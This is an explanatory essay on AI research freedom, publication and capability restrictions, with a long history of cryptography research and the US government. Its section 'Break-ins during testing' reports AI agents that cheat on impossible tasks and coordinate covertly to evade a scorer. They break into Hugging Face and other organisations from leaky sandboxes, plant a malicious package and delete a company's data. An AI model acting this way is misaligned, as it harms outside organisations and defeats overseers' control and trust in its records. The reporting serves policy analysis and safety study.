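# Freedom of research and publication in AI policy, and the case for restricting dangerous capabilities

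## What research freedom covers and what it is weighed against

Research freedom is the freedom to choose what to study, to study it, and to publish the results. In artificial intelligence, researchers publish papers, but also code and trained models, which other people can run. Some researchers and companies hold that AI policy should protect this freedom before anything else. Others hold that certain AI capabilities are dangerous enough to justify limits on what people study, release or disclose. Nuclear physicists had a similar debate in 1940, and cryptographers and virologists have had it since.

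The European Commission's *ERA Act*, proposed on 2 December 2026, would set minimum standards for the freedom of scientific research across the EU, and these give a fair idea of the freedom's core. According to Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom*, researchers could frame their own questions, choose their own methods and draw conclusions that public authorities dislike. They could also choose the form, medium and timing of publication, subject to lawful agreements with funders. They would gain no right to funding, and the proposal is still far from becoming law.

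### Five things that can be free or restricted

"Form and medium" can mean many things when the result is a computer program. A rule about AI research may apply to doing the research, publishing a paper, publishing code, releasing a model's weights, or disclosing what a model has discovered. These differ in how much they help a stranger use the result, and in whether they can be undone.

While research stays inside a laboratory, few people can use it, and a government or company can still halt it, monitor it or cut its funding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises a 2025 US executive order that told federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger traits) until officials had written new oversight rules. Some AI proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature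 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict work on training methods that significantly raise the general abilities of AI systems or drastically cut the computing power they need. Officials would class each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, which means they would monitor it. Research on medical diagnosis or industrial automation would remain unrestricted.

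Such a treaty would be hard to enforce because people can develop ideas without a factory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses this problem. Relevant factors include the computing power researchers need to test ideas, the small number of people who can currently advance the frontier, and the likely automation of the research itself.

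A government can also restrict research by targeting researchers. In May 2025 the US State Department announced that it would exclude noncitizens who study misinformation, content moderation and related subjects, and it later threatened to deport them. The policy banned no papers, but *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias 2026) describes an early-career computer scientist who stopped travelling to conferences and changed research topic because of it. A federal court blocked the policy in July 2026.

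A reader needs skill, equipment and money to turn a paper's idea into something that works, and this is hard when the work involves physical materials. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to push the cost of producing hypotheses towards zero while laboratory testing stays expensive. That bottleneck slows malicious chemists as well as honest ones. But publication can't be undone, because readers keep what they learned even if a journal retracts the paper.

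Publishing code makes research easier to use, because a machine carries out steps that a reader would otherwise have to understand and reproduce. But to build a large AI model, someone with the training code still needs the data and a great many chips.

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that make it work, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. A company that serves a model over the internet can correct it, ban a user or switch it off, but once the company posts the weights, it can do none of this to the copies people download. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restriction, worry in *Governing AI R&D* that users could remove a released model's safeguards by further training, and that a dangerous model would then spare malicious actors much of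 the expense that now holds them back.

A model's discoveries need separate consideration. A model may find a flaw in widely used software, and the description of that flaw may fit in a paragraph that anyone can use without access to the model. How much the description enables depends entirely on what the model found. Like a paper, it cannot be withdrawn once published, but it harms few people after engineers repair the flaw. Security researchers therefore practise responsible disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness about it before telling the public. This practice assumes that somebody can fix the weakness reasonably soon.

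### Dangerous capability, dual use and marginal risk

Three terms recur whenever people argue for or against a restriction, and locks illustrate all of them.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into critical systems. Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a study of how locks fail can help both locksmiths and burglars. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and knowledge. Publishing a guide to opening cheap padlocks adds almost no risk if the local library already has books on the subject, but publishing the combination to a bank's vault adds a good deal.

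Much of the confusion in these debates comes from treating "dual-use", "dangerous capability" and "marginal risk" as interchangeable. So much of biology and computer security is dual-use that the label is little help in deciding what to restrict. A dangerous capability is a property of a model, and a tester can look for it by examining that model alone. Marginal risk also depends on what else is available, so it changes over time. A release may be reckless one year and nearly harmless two years later, after others have published something similar. Marginal risk is also hard to measure, and disputes over open-weight models are largely about attempts to measure it.

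### The ladder of restrictions

Restrictions run from a scientist's private decision to keep quiet up to an order backed by criminal law.

| Restriction | How it works | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary restraint | Researchers hold back a result or drop a project on their own judgment | Researchers, journals, companies |
| Staged release | A developer publishes a model in steps, from smaller or more limited versions to the full one, while watching for misuse | The developer |
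| Structured access | People use the model through a controlled service and never receive the weights | The developer |
| Pre-release testing | Testers check a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone makes it available | The developer, or a government that requires the test |
| Licensing | Nobody may build, release or export the thing without a permit | A government agency |
| Secrecy order | An authority forbids disclosure | A government |

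The order is approximate. A test that a model must pass before release is effectively a licence. Prepublication review, in which an author submits a paper to an authority before publishing it, ranks higher on the ladder if the authority must approve the paper than if it may only comment. Publication norms and the culture of a research field are softer influences, below the bottom rung. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) counts both among the means of governing dual-use work, and adds that many of the safety tests now in use do not yet suit AI systems that do science.

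The one famous success of voluntary restraint began in February 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard started withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Colleagues did the same, although the basic science of fission was already public. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, the most important result they withheld was that graphite works very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. The episode shows that withholding one fact can matter, though it mattered here because the German scientists made a mistake.

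Governments already license aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Mark and Scher would adapt licensing to AI by requiring developers to demonstrate safety before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it. Export control is another form of licensing, and it can apply to research within a single country. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", so even a conversation between colleagues in the same laboratory may need a permit.

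The US Atomic Energy Act is the strictest of these restrictions. Under it, certain nuclear information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Mark and Scher treat the act as a precedent for classifying AI research.

### The legal footing

The law on both sides of the Atlantic protects research freedom but permits limits on it. In the United States the protection comes from the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and which courts have broadly applied to academic work. How far it covers AI is unsettled, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody discusses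 number by number. If they are right, weights have the weakest claim to protection even though they enable the most. The government faces the strictest test when it tries to stop a publication in advance. It must show that publishing will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case over a leaked Defense Department study. A licensing scheme is more likely to survive in court if it has clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

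Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "the arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint". The official explanation of the article allows limits on this freedom, and Article 52 sets the conditions for limiting any Charter right. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be a necessary and proportionate way to serve a genuine public interest or protect the rights of others.

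Article 15(3) of the 1966 UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Kinzelbach's *The origin and contested meaning of freedom* traces that wording through the covenant's negotiations and back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which interprets the covenant, recognises a right "in principle" to publish one's results but describes the freedom as "not absolute". If several measures would achieve the same aim, a state must choose the least restrictive. The committee places a strict burden of justification on states that limit the content of research. It applies the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious harm before the science is certain, more broadly to how people use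 the results.

### A priority rule or a balance

No legal system treats research freedom as absolute, so policymakers who want to protect it have to decide how much weight to give it. They can give it priority, so that it prevails unless someone makes a strong, specific case for restriction. Or they can balance it against interests such as security, public health or a country's economic position, and then it may lose even if no one has made such a case.

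The two approaches agree in easy cases but disagree when the evidence is weak. Suppose reviewers think there is a one-in-fifty chance that a paper will help somebody do serious harm, but they cannot name a likely culprit or the steps from paper to harm. Under a priority rule, the author can publish because restriction requires a specific case and the reviewers have only a vague worry. Under a balance, the reviewers weigh that chance against the value of the work and may hold the paper back if the possible harm is large enough. The choice is therefore largely about who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Supporters of a priority rule usually add that the law can target harmful uses directly.

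Existing law contains both priority rules and balancing tests. The Pentagon Papers test is a priority rule with a very high bar, and the UN committee's strict burden for limits on content comes close to one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends something closer to a balancing test for AI-enabled biology. Before the work begins, reviewers would assess what the model can do, what the researchers intend, whether a safer alternative exists, and which safeguards are in place. The draft treaty on superintelligence is neither, because it would reverse the presumption in favor of freedom for the research it prohibits.

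*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that clear rules and safe harbours free researchers from legal uncertainty, so governance and openness are "complementary rather than competing objectives". This is plausible for a duty to document a model, which requires some paperwork from its developer, but much less plausible for a secrecy order, which works only by stopping someone from publishing.

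### Four questions for any restriction

Arguments this general rarely persuade anyone, and particular restrictions are easier to judge. It helps to ask what was restricted, who decided, on what evidence, and whether the restriction worked.

An American court has squarely addressed the "born secret" rule in only one case. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret", and a federal district judge stopped publication at the government's request. The restriction applied to a piece of writing, several steps away from a weapon. The evidence in the case is weaker than it looks. The government had ample proof of what hydrogen bombs do, and the judge's reasoning, as Mark and Scher recount it, rested on that destructive potential. But marginal risk depends on how much the article would have helped someone trying to build a bomb. The restriction also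 failed to keep the information secret. A newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing it, and the government dropped the case before any higher court could rule on it.

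## The proposal to regulate uses of AI and leave research alone

Yann LeCun is one of the clearest advocates of research freedom in AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up building AI that can predict events in the physical world. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he has not come to think AI very dangerous.

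On 26 January 2026, Yann LeCun gave evidence to a group of British parliamentarians. "Do not regulate research and development," he told them, according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He wanted regulation of AI deployments that could greatly affect people's rights. The group's own record, APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), reports his argument that rules on research would slow innovation, stop researchers from working together, damage open-source projects and favour large companies. When the parliamentarians asked if the UK needed an AI bill, he replied that a bill to build infrastructure would help but a bill to regulate the technology itself would hurt. He also compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915, according to the law firm CMS's notes on the session, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary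 Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

LeCun's speech at UN Open Source Week in New York, given on 23 June 2026 according to Richardson's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, was more about access to finished models than about research. According to the United Nations transcript, he called limiting access to AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. A few days earlier in Paris, he had attacked new US limits on foreigners' use of Anthropic's models, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026).

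LeCun defended the freedom to investigate in January and the freedom to obtain a working model in June. He treats these as one cause, but they need different arguments.

Twenty-one organisations, most of them think tanks, took a similar position in 2023 when they signed *A Global Declaration on Free and Open AI*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. They asked governments not to restrict "building and sharing AI models and training data", and wrote that when security concerns arise, "it is essential that freedom takes precedence". For exports they gave freedom less priority, accepting that governments may impose the restrictions "necessary for legitimate security concerns". The two positions are hard to combine, because anyone who posts model weights on the internet exports them to every country at once.

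The signatories agree with LeCun about research and weights, but they would also protect many uses of AI, including finding and spreading information. LeCun wants governments to regulate uses that affect people's rights. He also sees proprietary AI as a danger, whereas the signatories expect open and closed models to compete and are content with that.

### Five premises

The argument for leaving research alone depends on five separate premises, some of which support publishing papers much more strongly than they support releasing model weights.

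| Premise | Support for publishing papers | Support for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Open work finds errors faster | Strong: readers can check the methods and repeat the experiments | Partial: outsiders can examine the model, but nobody can repair every copy |
| Rules on research favour large companies | Strong: small groups cannot afford permits and lawyers | Strong: small firms build on models they could never train |
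| Control of AI by a few is itself a danger | Weak: a paper is of little use to a country without chips | Strong: a country can adapt a model it has downloaded |
| Knowledge cannot be contained | Strong: other people will have the same idea | Weak, until somebody else releases a comparable model |
| Harm happens when somebody uses a system | Strong: a paper does nothing until a reader acts on it | Partial: the same is true of weights, but the developer can no longer see or stop the use |

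LeCun supports the claim about errors with the history of the internet. In the late 1990s a company that wanted a website bought proprietary machines and software from firms such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years open-source software running on ordinary hardware had replaced them, and LeCun maintains that it was more secure as well as cheaper. But faults in a model are harder to fix than faults in web server software. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and send everyone an update. A model's faults lie somewhere in billions of numbers, and a malicious user has no reason to install the improved version. A defender of open release could reply that outsiders who have the weights can run experiments that a company's online service does not allow, and may find faults the company missed. That is a good reason to give the weights to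 many researchers, but not necessarily to everybody.

The claim about large companies concerns motives as much as costs. A big firm can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, but a university group can't. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, goes further and accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he means that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. LeCun made much the same accusation shortly before leaving Meta, after Anthropic had reported a large cyberattack carried out with AI. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he believed Anthropic was trying to shut out open-source competitors.

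A danger can be real whatever the motives of the people who warn of it, and their accusers have interests too. LeCun's own company is committed to open source, and Meta, his employer when he first made these arguments, hoped to earn money from services built around its open models, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. A safety rule also need not favour large companies. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes a bill that would put expensive requirements on the leading closed laboratories and none on open models, and complains that opponents still call it an attack on open source. A defender of the proposal can answer that exemptions for small developers go out of date, because as computing power gets cheaper, a rule that applies above a fixed amount of it will eventually cover universities as well as large companies. That is a better reason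 to revise the threshold regularly than to have no rule.

LeCun's greatest concern is control of AI by a few. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he thinks every assistant is biased, so people need many different ones, just as they need many newspapers. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, so he wants them to share an open one. He helped start Project Tapestry for this purpose. Each partner would keep its own data, train on its own computers, and share only the numbers learned in training. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case in July 2026, within days of an industry letter supporting open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

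A variety of assistants does not require everyone to have the most powerful models. At the UN, LeCun gave the example of Indian farmers who wear smart glasses and ask an assistant what disease is attacking a crop. He said that small models, some of which can run locally, are enough for much of this work. A government could restrict a handful of models that are very good at breaking into computers without affecting the farmers' assistants. LeCun's best reply is his remark in the same speech that "people will just use the best system that's around". If all the best systems are proprietary, the variety may exist but hardly anyone will use it. How serious this is depends on how much quality users would give up for an assistant that suits their language and culture, which he did not estimate.

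The claim that knowledge cannot be contained is harder to reconcile with the rest of LeCun's case. He called open AI platforms "the direction of history" and expects the US limits on Anthropic's models to have little effect in the end. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 LeCun compared the position of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic. Historians dispute how strict that ban was, but Ottoman Muslims printed almost nothing in Arabic script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. If a ban was responsible, this history is excellent evidence both that restricting knowledge does great damage and that a government can restrict it.

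LeCun can escape part of this difficulty, because a restriction may stop honest people but not determined ones, which would make it both harmful and useless. Whether that happens depends on what the government is trying to contain. An idea is hard to contain because it may occur to several people in the same year. Model weights are easier to contain because they are very expensive to produce and their owner can keep them on guarded computers. Once the weights are released, the owner can no longer contain them, as Amodei warned the US Congress in 2023.

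### Bostrom's case against spreading some knowledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the general case that some knowledge should not spread. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without the details, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points out a danger that was already public, so a clumsy ban can create one by drawing attention to what it forbids.

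In these terms, a paper on a new training method carries mostly an idea hazard. Releasing a model's weights is close to a pure data hazard, since everyone already knows that large language models exist and the release adds only the numbers. A person can therefore consistently worry about the release of weights without worrying about the publication of papers.

Bostrom allows that an unyielding commitment to free inquiry may be the best policy, and he does not conclude that governments should censor more. He suggests that the best reason for this commitment may itself be an information hazard. Norms of honest inquiry are fragile, and people who get used to making exceptions may lose them. This is probably a better argument for a priority rule than any analogy with printing, because Bostrom admits that free inquiry will sometimes do harm.

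In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines that in 1933 Leo Szilard, the physicist who later organised the withholding of fission research, found an easy way to make a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Few colleagues would agree to stop publishing unless this imaginary Szilard told them why, and telling them would spread the secret.

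The example is a problem for the proposal to regulate only uses. Laws against harmful uses work mainly by deterring people and punishing those who break them. That is adequate if most people can be deterred and society can survive what the rest do. If one person in a million would set off such a bomb regardless of the penalty, a country of sixty million would have sixty bombers, and prosecuting them afterwards would not undo the damage.

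However, Bostrom thinks a general halt to research would be very hard to achieve and would sacrifice great benefits. He puts more hope in strong global governance and in policing effective enough to catch people before they act, which he thinks would protect the world against a wider range of dangers. This partly agrees with LeCun, because it controls what people do with knowledge. But such policing would require more surveillance than most champions of research freedom would accept, so if a black ball exists, leaving research entirely alone may mean giving up a great deal of other freedom.

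LeCun answers that today's AI is nothing like a black ball. He told the UN audience that language models "almost never" provide information that a textbook or library lacks, which is a claim about marginal risk. He said that a recipe for a biological weapon is fairly easy to get, but that building the weapon is "incredibly complicated", especially for someone who wants to survive. He does not rely on companies' safeguards, because he admits that users can always find a way around them.

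This argument is much more convincing for physical objects than for software. Someone with a working attack on a computer system does not need a laboratory, and a newly discovered flaw is not in any library. LeCun himself made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he said models can invent new things "a little bit", and computer attacks consist of code. For cybersecurity he therefore argued instead that defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, and that they are "certainly" faster, smarter and more numerous than attackers. He gave no evidence for this, and a serious test of it began about two weeks later.

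### Break-ins during testing

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies were testing the models at the time, which is a form of research. Nobody had released the models for this purpose or told them to attack those organisations.

The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can attack software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

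OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them for getting the codes the wrong way. They sought information about how the scorer worked from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent found login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. On 11 July agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

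Anthropic's incidents were smaller. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. Each time, the testers had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, copied its users' data and deleted records.

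If running a test counts as using a model, one can still say that harm happens only when somebody uses a system. But then regulating uses means regulating experiments, and governments would no longer be leaving research alone. If "use" means offering a product to the public, the premise is false, because these models did their damage before anyone offered them for such work. LeCun's proposal depends on a clear boundary between research and deployment, and an agent with an internet connection can cross it by itself.

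LeCun does not think the incidents change anything. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed", and the break-ins "totally preventable".

He is largely right about the sandboxes. In its September assessment, Anthropic also concluded that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as planned. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws similarly conventional lessons from the Hugging Face attack, such as isolating whatever runs code and giving each account as few permissions as possible.

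His claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is less well supported. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and over 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the time joined it anyway. Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the target was real, the model continued until the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

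In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR and Redwood investigators called that attack "a major warning shot", nearly the opposite of LeCun's reading.

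### Containing an experiment and limiting an inquiry

A defender of research freedom would do better to acknowledge the problem and distinguish rules about how to contain an experiment from rules about what scientists may investigate or publish. Biologists who work with dangerous microbes wear protective suits and filter the air, but they remain free to investigate any question about the microbes. Similarly, a government could require laboratories to cut off internet access when they test a model's ability to attack computers, and to keep records that the model cannot alter. About 7 per cent of the OpenAI records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained some faked commands. LeCun could accept such a rule without giving up much of his position. He said at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets if there are proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤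 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Aircraft makers have to follow safety standards long before their planes carry passengers.

The aftermath gives this answer some support. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training, while it improved monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. Most of the training then resumed. Nothing in these incidents suggests that withholding a paper would have made anyone safer.

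If anything, the incidents are evidence for the premise that openness helps people find errors. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while collecting records to share with METR, having missed it in its own search. It also withdrew its original explanation that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and it published the full record of the Mythos 5 case so that others could study it. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Willison (2026) considers the attack the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. That supports LeCun's argument about defenders, although the defenders at Hugging Face did not keep the agents out.

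Containment rules could favour large companies, as LeCun fears, because sealed computers and constant monitoring cost money. Applying the rules only to tests of dangerous capabilities would spare most university research. Some experiments need a live internet connection, because a model may behave differently without one. For these, a government would have to choose between a less realistic test and a more dangerous one.

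Containment works less well as an answer when a model's weights are published. OpenAI and Anthropic could pause their tests, search their records and rebuild their sandboxes because they knew where the models were running. If a company publishes the weights of a similar model, anyone can run it in a sandbox as insecure as OpenAI's, and inspectors won't know where it is running.

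## Cryptography research and the US government, 1977 to 2000

Until the 1970s, governments did almost all the work in cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret. In the United States the leading body was the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. Although they had used no classified material, the NSA regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). For more than twenty years afterwards, the US government looked for a way to limit such work.

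### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, about a conference it was planning at Cornell University. He gave only a home address, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting weapons. These rules classed encryption devices as munitions and also covered technical information about them. Offenders could go to prison for two years.

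Stanford's lawyer thought that the law allowed Hellman to publish, but could not promise that a court would agree. He warned Hellman that if he lost, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised two student authors not to speak, so Hellman presented their papers while they stood on the stage. Nobody was prosecuted. Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote the letter, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Although Meyer was an employee without any authority, his letter changed who spoke at the conference, because the rules were so broad that nobody could be sure he was wrong.

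The government then issued two official secrecy orders. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office forbade Davida to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not give a reason, an end date or a way to appeal. It sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Inman had chosen to "err on the side of national security" in their case, according to an NSA history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021). Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government lifted Davida's in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

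A secrecy order of this kind works because inventors must show their inventions to the Patent Office to get a patent. Academics who only want to publish a paper do not have to show it to the government, so the NSA needed another way to restrict their publications.

### Inman's case for limits

Inman was puzzled at first that academics cared about codes, since almost the only buyers of encryption he knew of were governments and drug dealers. He went to California to ask why, and researchers at Stanford and elsewhere told him that businesses were starting to send valuable information between computers and that the government was not going to protect it.

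He accepted that the need was real, but he wasn't persuaded that publication was safe. In a speech in March 1979 he publicly explained the NSA's fears. A paper might alert a foreign government to flaws in its own codes, which it would then replace with codes that the NSA couldn't read, or it might expose weaknesses in American codes. Governments replace their equipment slowly, which increased the second danger. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 some American machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

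Inman had good historical examples of the value of codebreaking. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, mentions the American naval victory at Midway and the arms talks of 1972, in which American diplomats knew the Soviet negotiating positions. These examples show how much the country would lose if foreign codes became unreadable, but not how much any particular academic paper would contribute to that loss. The government's case against *The Progressive* had the same gap. Secrecy also posed a security risk of its own. As Hellman had argued in 1977, if foreign agents could tamper with bank records, weak commercial encryption was itself a danger to the country.

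Inman wanted a law, and the NSA proposed making it a crime to publish certain cryptographic information without a licence if publication was likely to have a "discernible adverse impact on the national security". The NSA's own history describes the bill as "dead on arrival" in Congress. The agency could not rely on the arms rules either, because in May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that using them to license the ideas of private cryptographers was unconstitutional. The government might have fixed this, as the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) explains, by writing precise standards for refusing a licence and taking each refusal promptly to a judge, but it did neither.

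### The voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered making authors submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA. They rejected this partly because they had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

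In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could still ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

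Accounts of how well this worked conflict. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure by 1982, in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. The NSA objected to only two, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce calls the system a failure and quotes a 1982 book's claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein's figures are better evidence than a general impression, and they suggest that many researchers cooperated.

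Nobody outside the process knows what the two papers would have revealed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review prevented any harm. The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper whose author might not submit it, and a voluntary system could not compel submission. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart", as Inman put it, because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

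Conditions in 1981 were unusually favourable. A few dozen people, most of whom worked with one another, did nearly all the research, and the NSA knew the subject at least as well as they did. Wallerstein warned that other sciences lacked these advantages, and AI certainly lacks such a small, close research community.

### Grants and standards

The NSA also tried to influence which research received funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, let the NSA comment on grant proposals in cryptography but kept the final decision. The NSA approved a proposal from Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used the grant to help develop RSA, an encryption system that Corrigan-Gibbs credits with securing most encrypted internet traffic by 2014. The NSA's expert reviewers would have tried to stop this project, the most important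 in their field, if they had recognised it, but according to the NSA's history, the proposal was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat".

The NSA had more control through technical standards. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try. The NSA wanted to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and it compromised with IBM on 56, which left 1/256 as many possible keys as 64 bits would have. In 1979 Inman called the accusation that the NSA had tampered with the standard "totally false". Declassified documents later showed that he was at best misleading. This is a good reason to be cautious when an agency defends a restriction with evidence that outsiders cannot see.

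### Directive 189 and the export exclusions

By the early 1980s the government was worried about Soviet use of American science in general. It commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that universities and open publication were only a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. The study led to the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive applies to "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

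Under the directive, the government may control federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it. Before awarding a grant, an agency must decide whether the work should be classified. It must also review its grants periodically, and may decide later that the work should be classified. Classified work is subject to the usual secrecy rules, but the government may not restrict how scientists carry out or report unclassified work, even if officials would like to keep it quiet.

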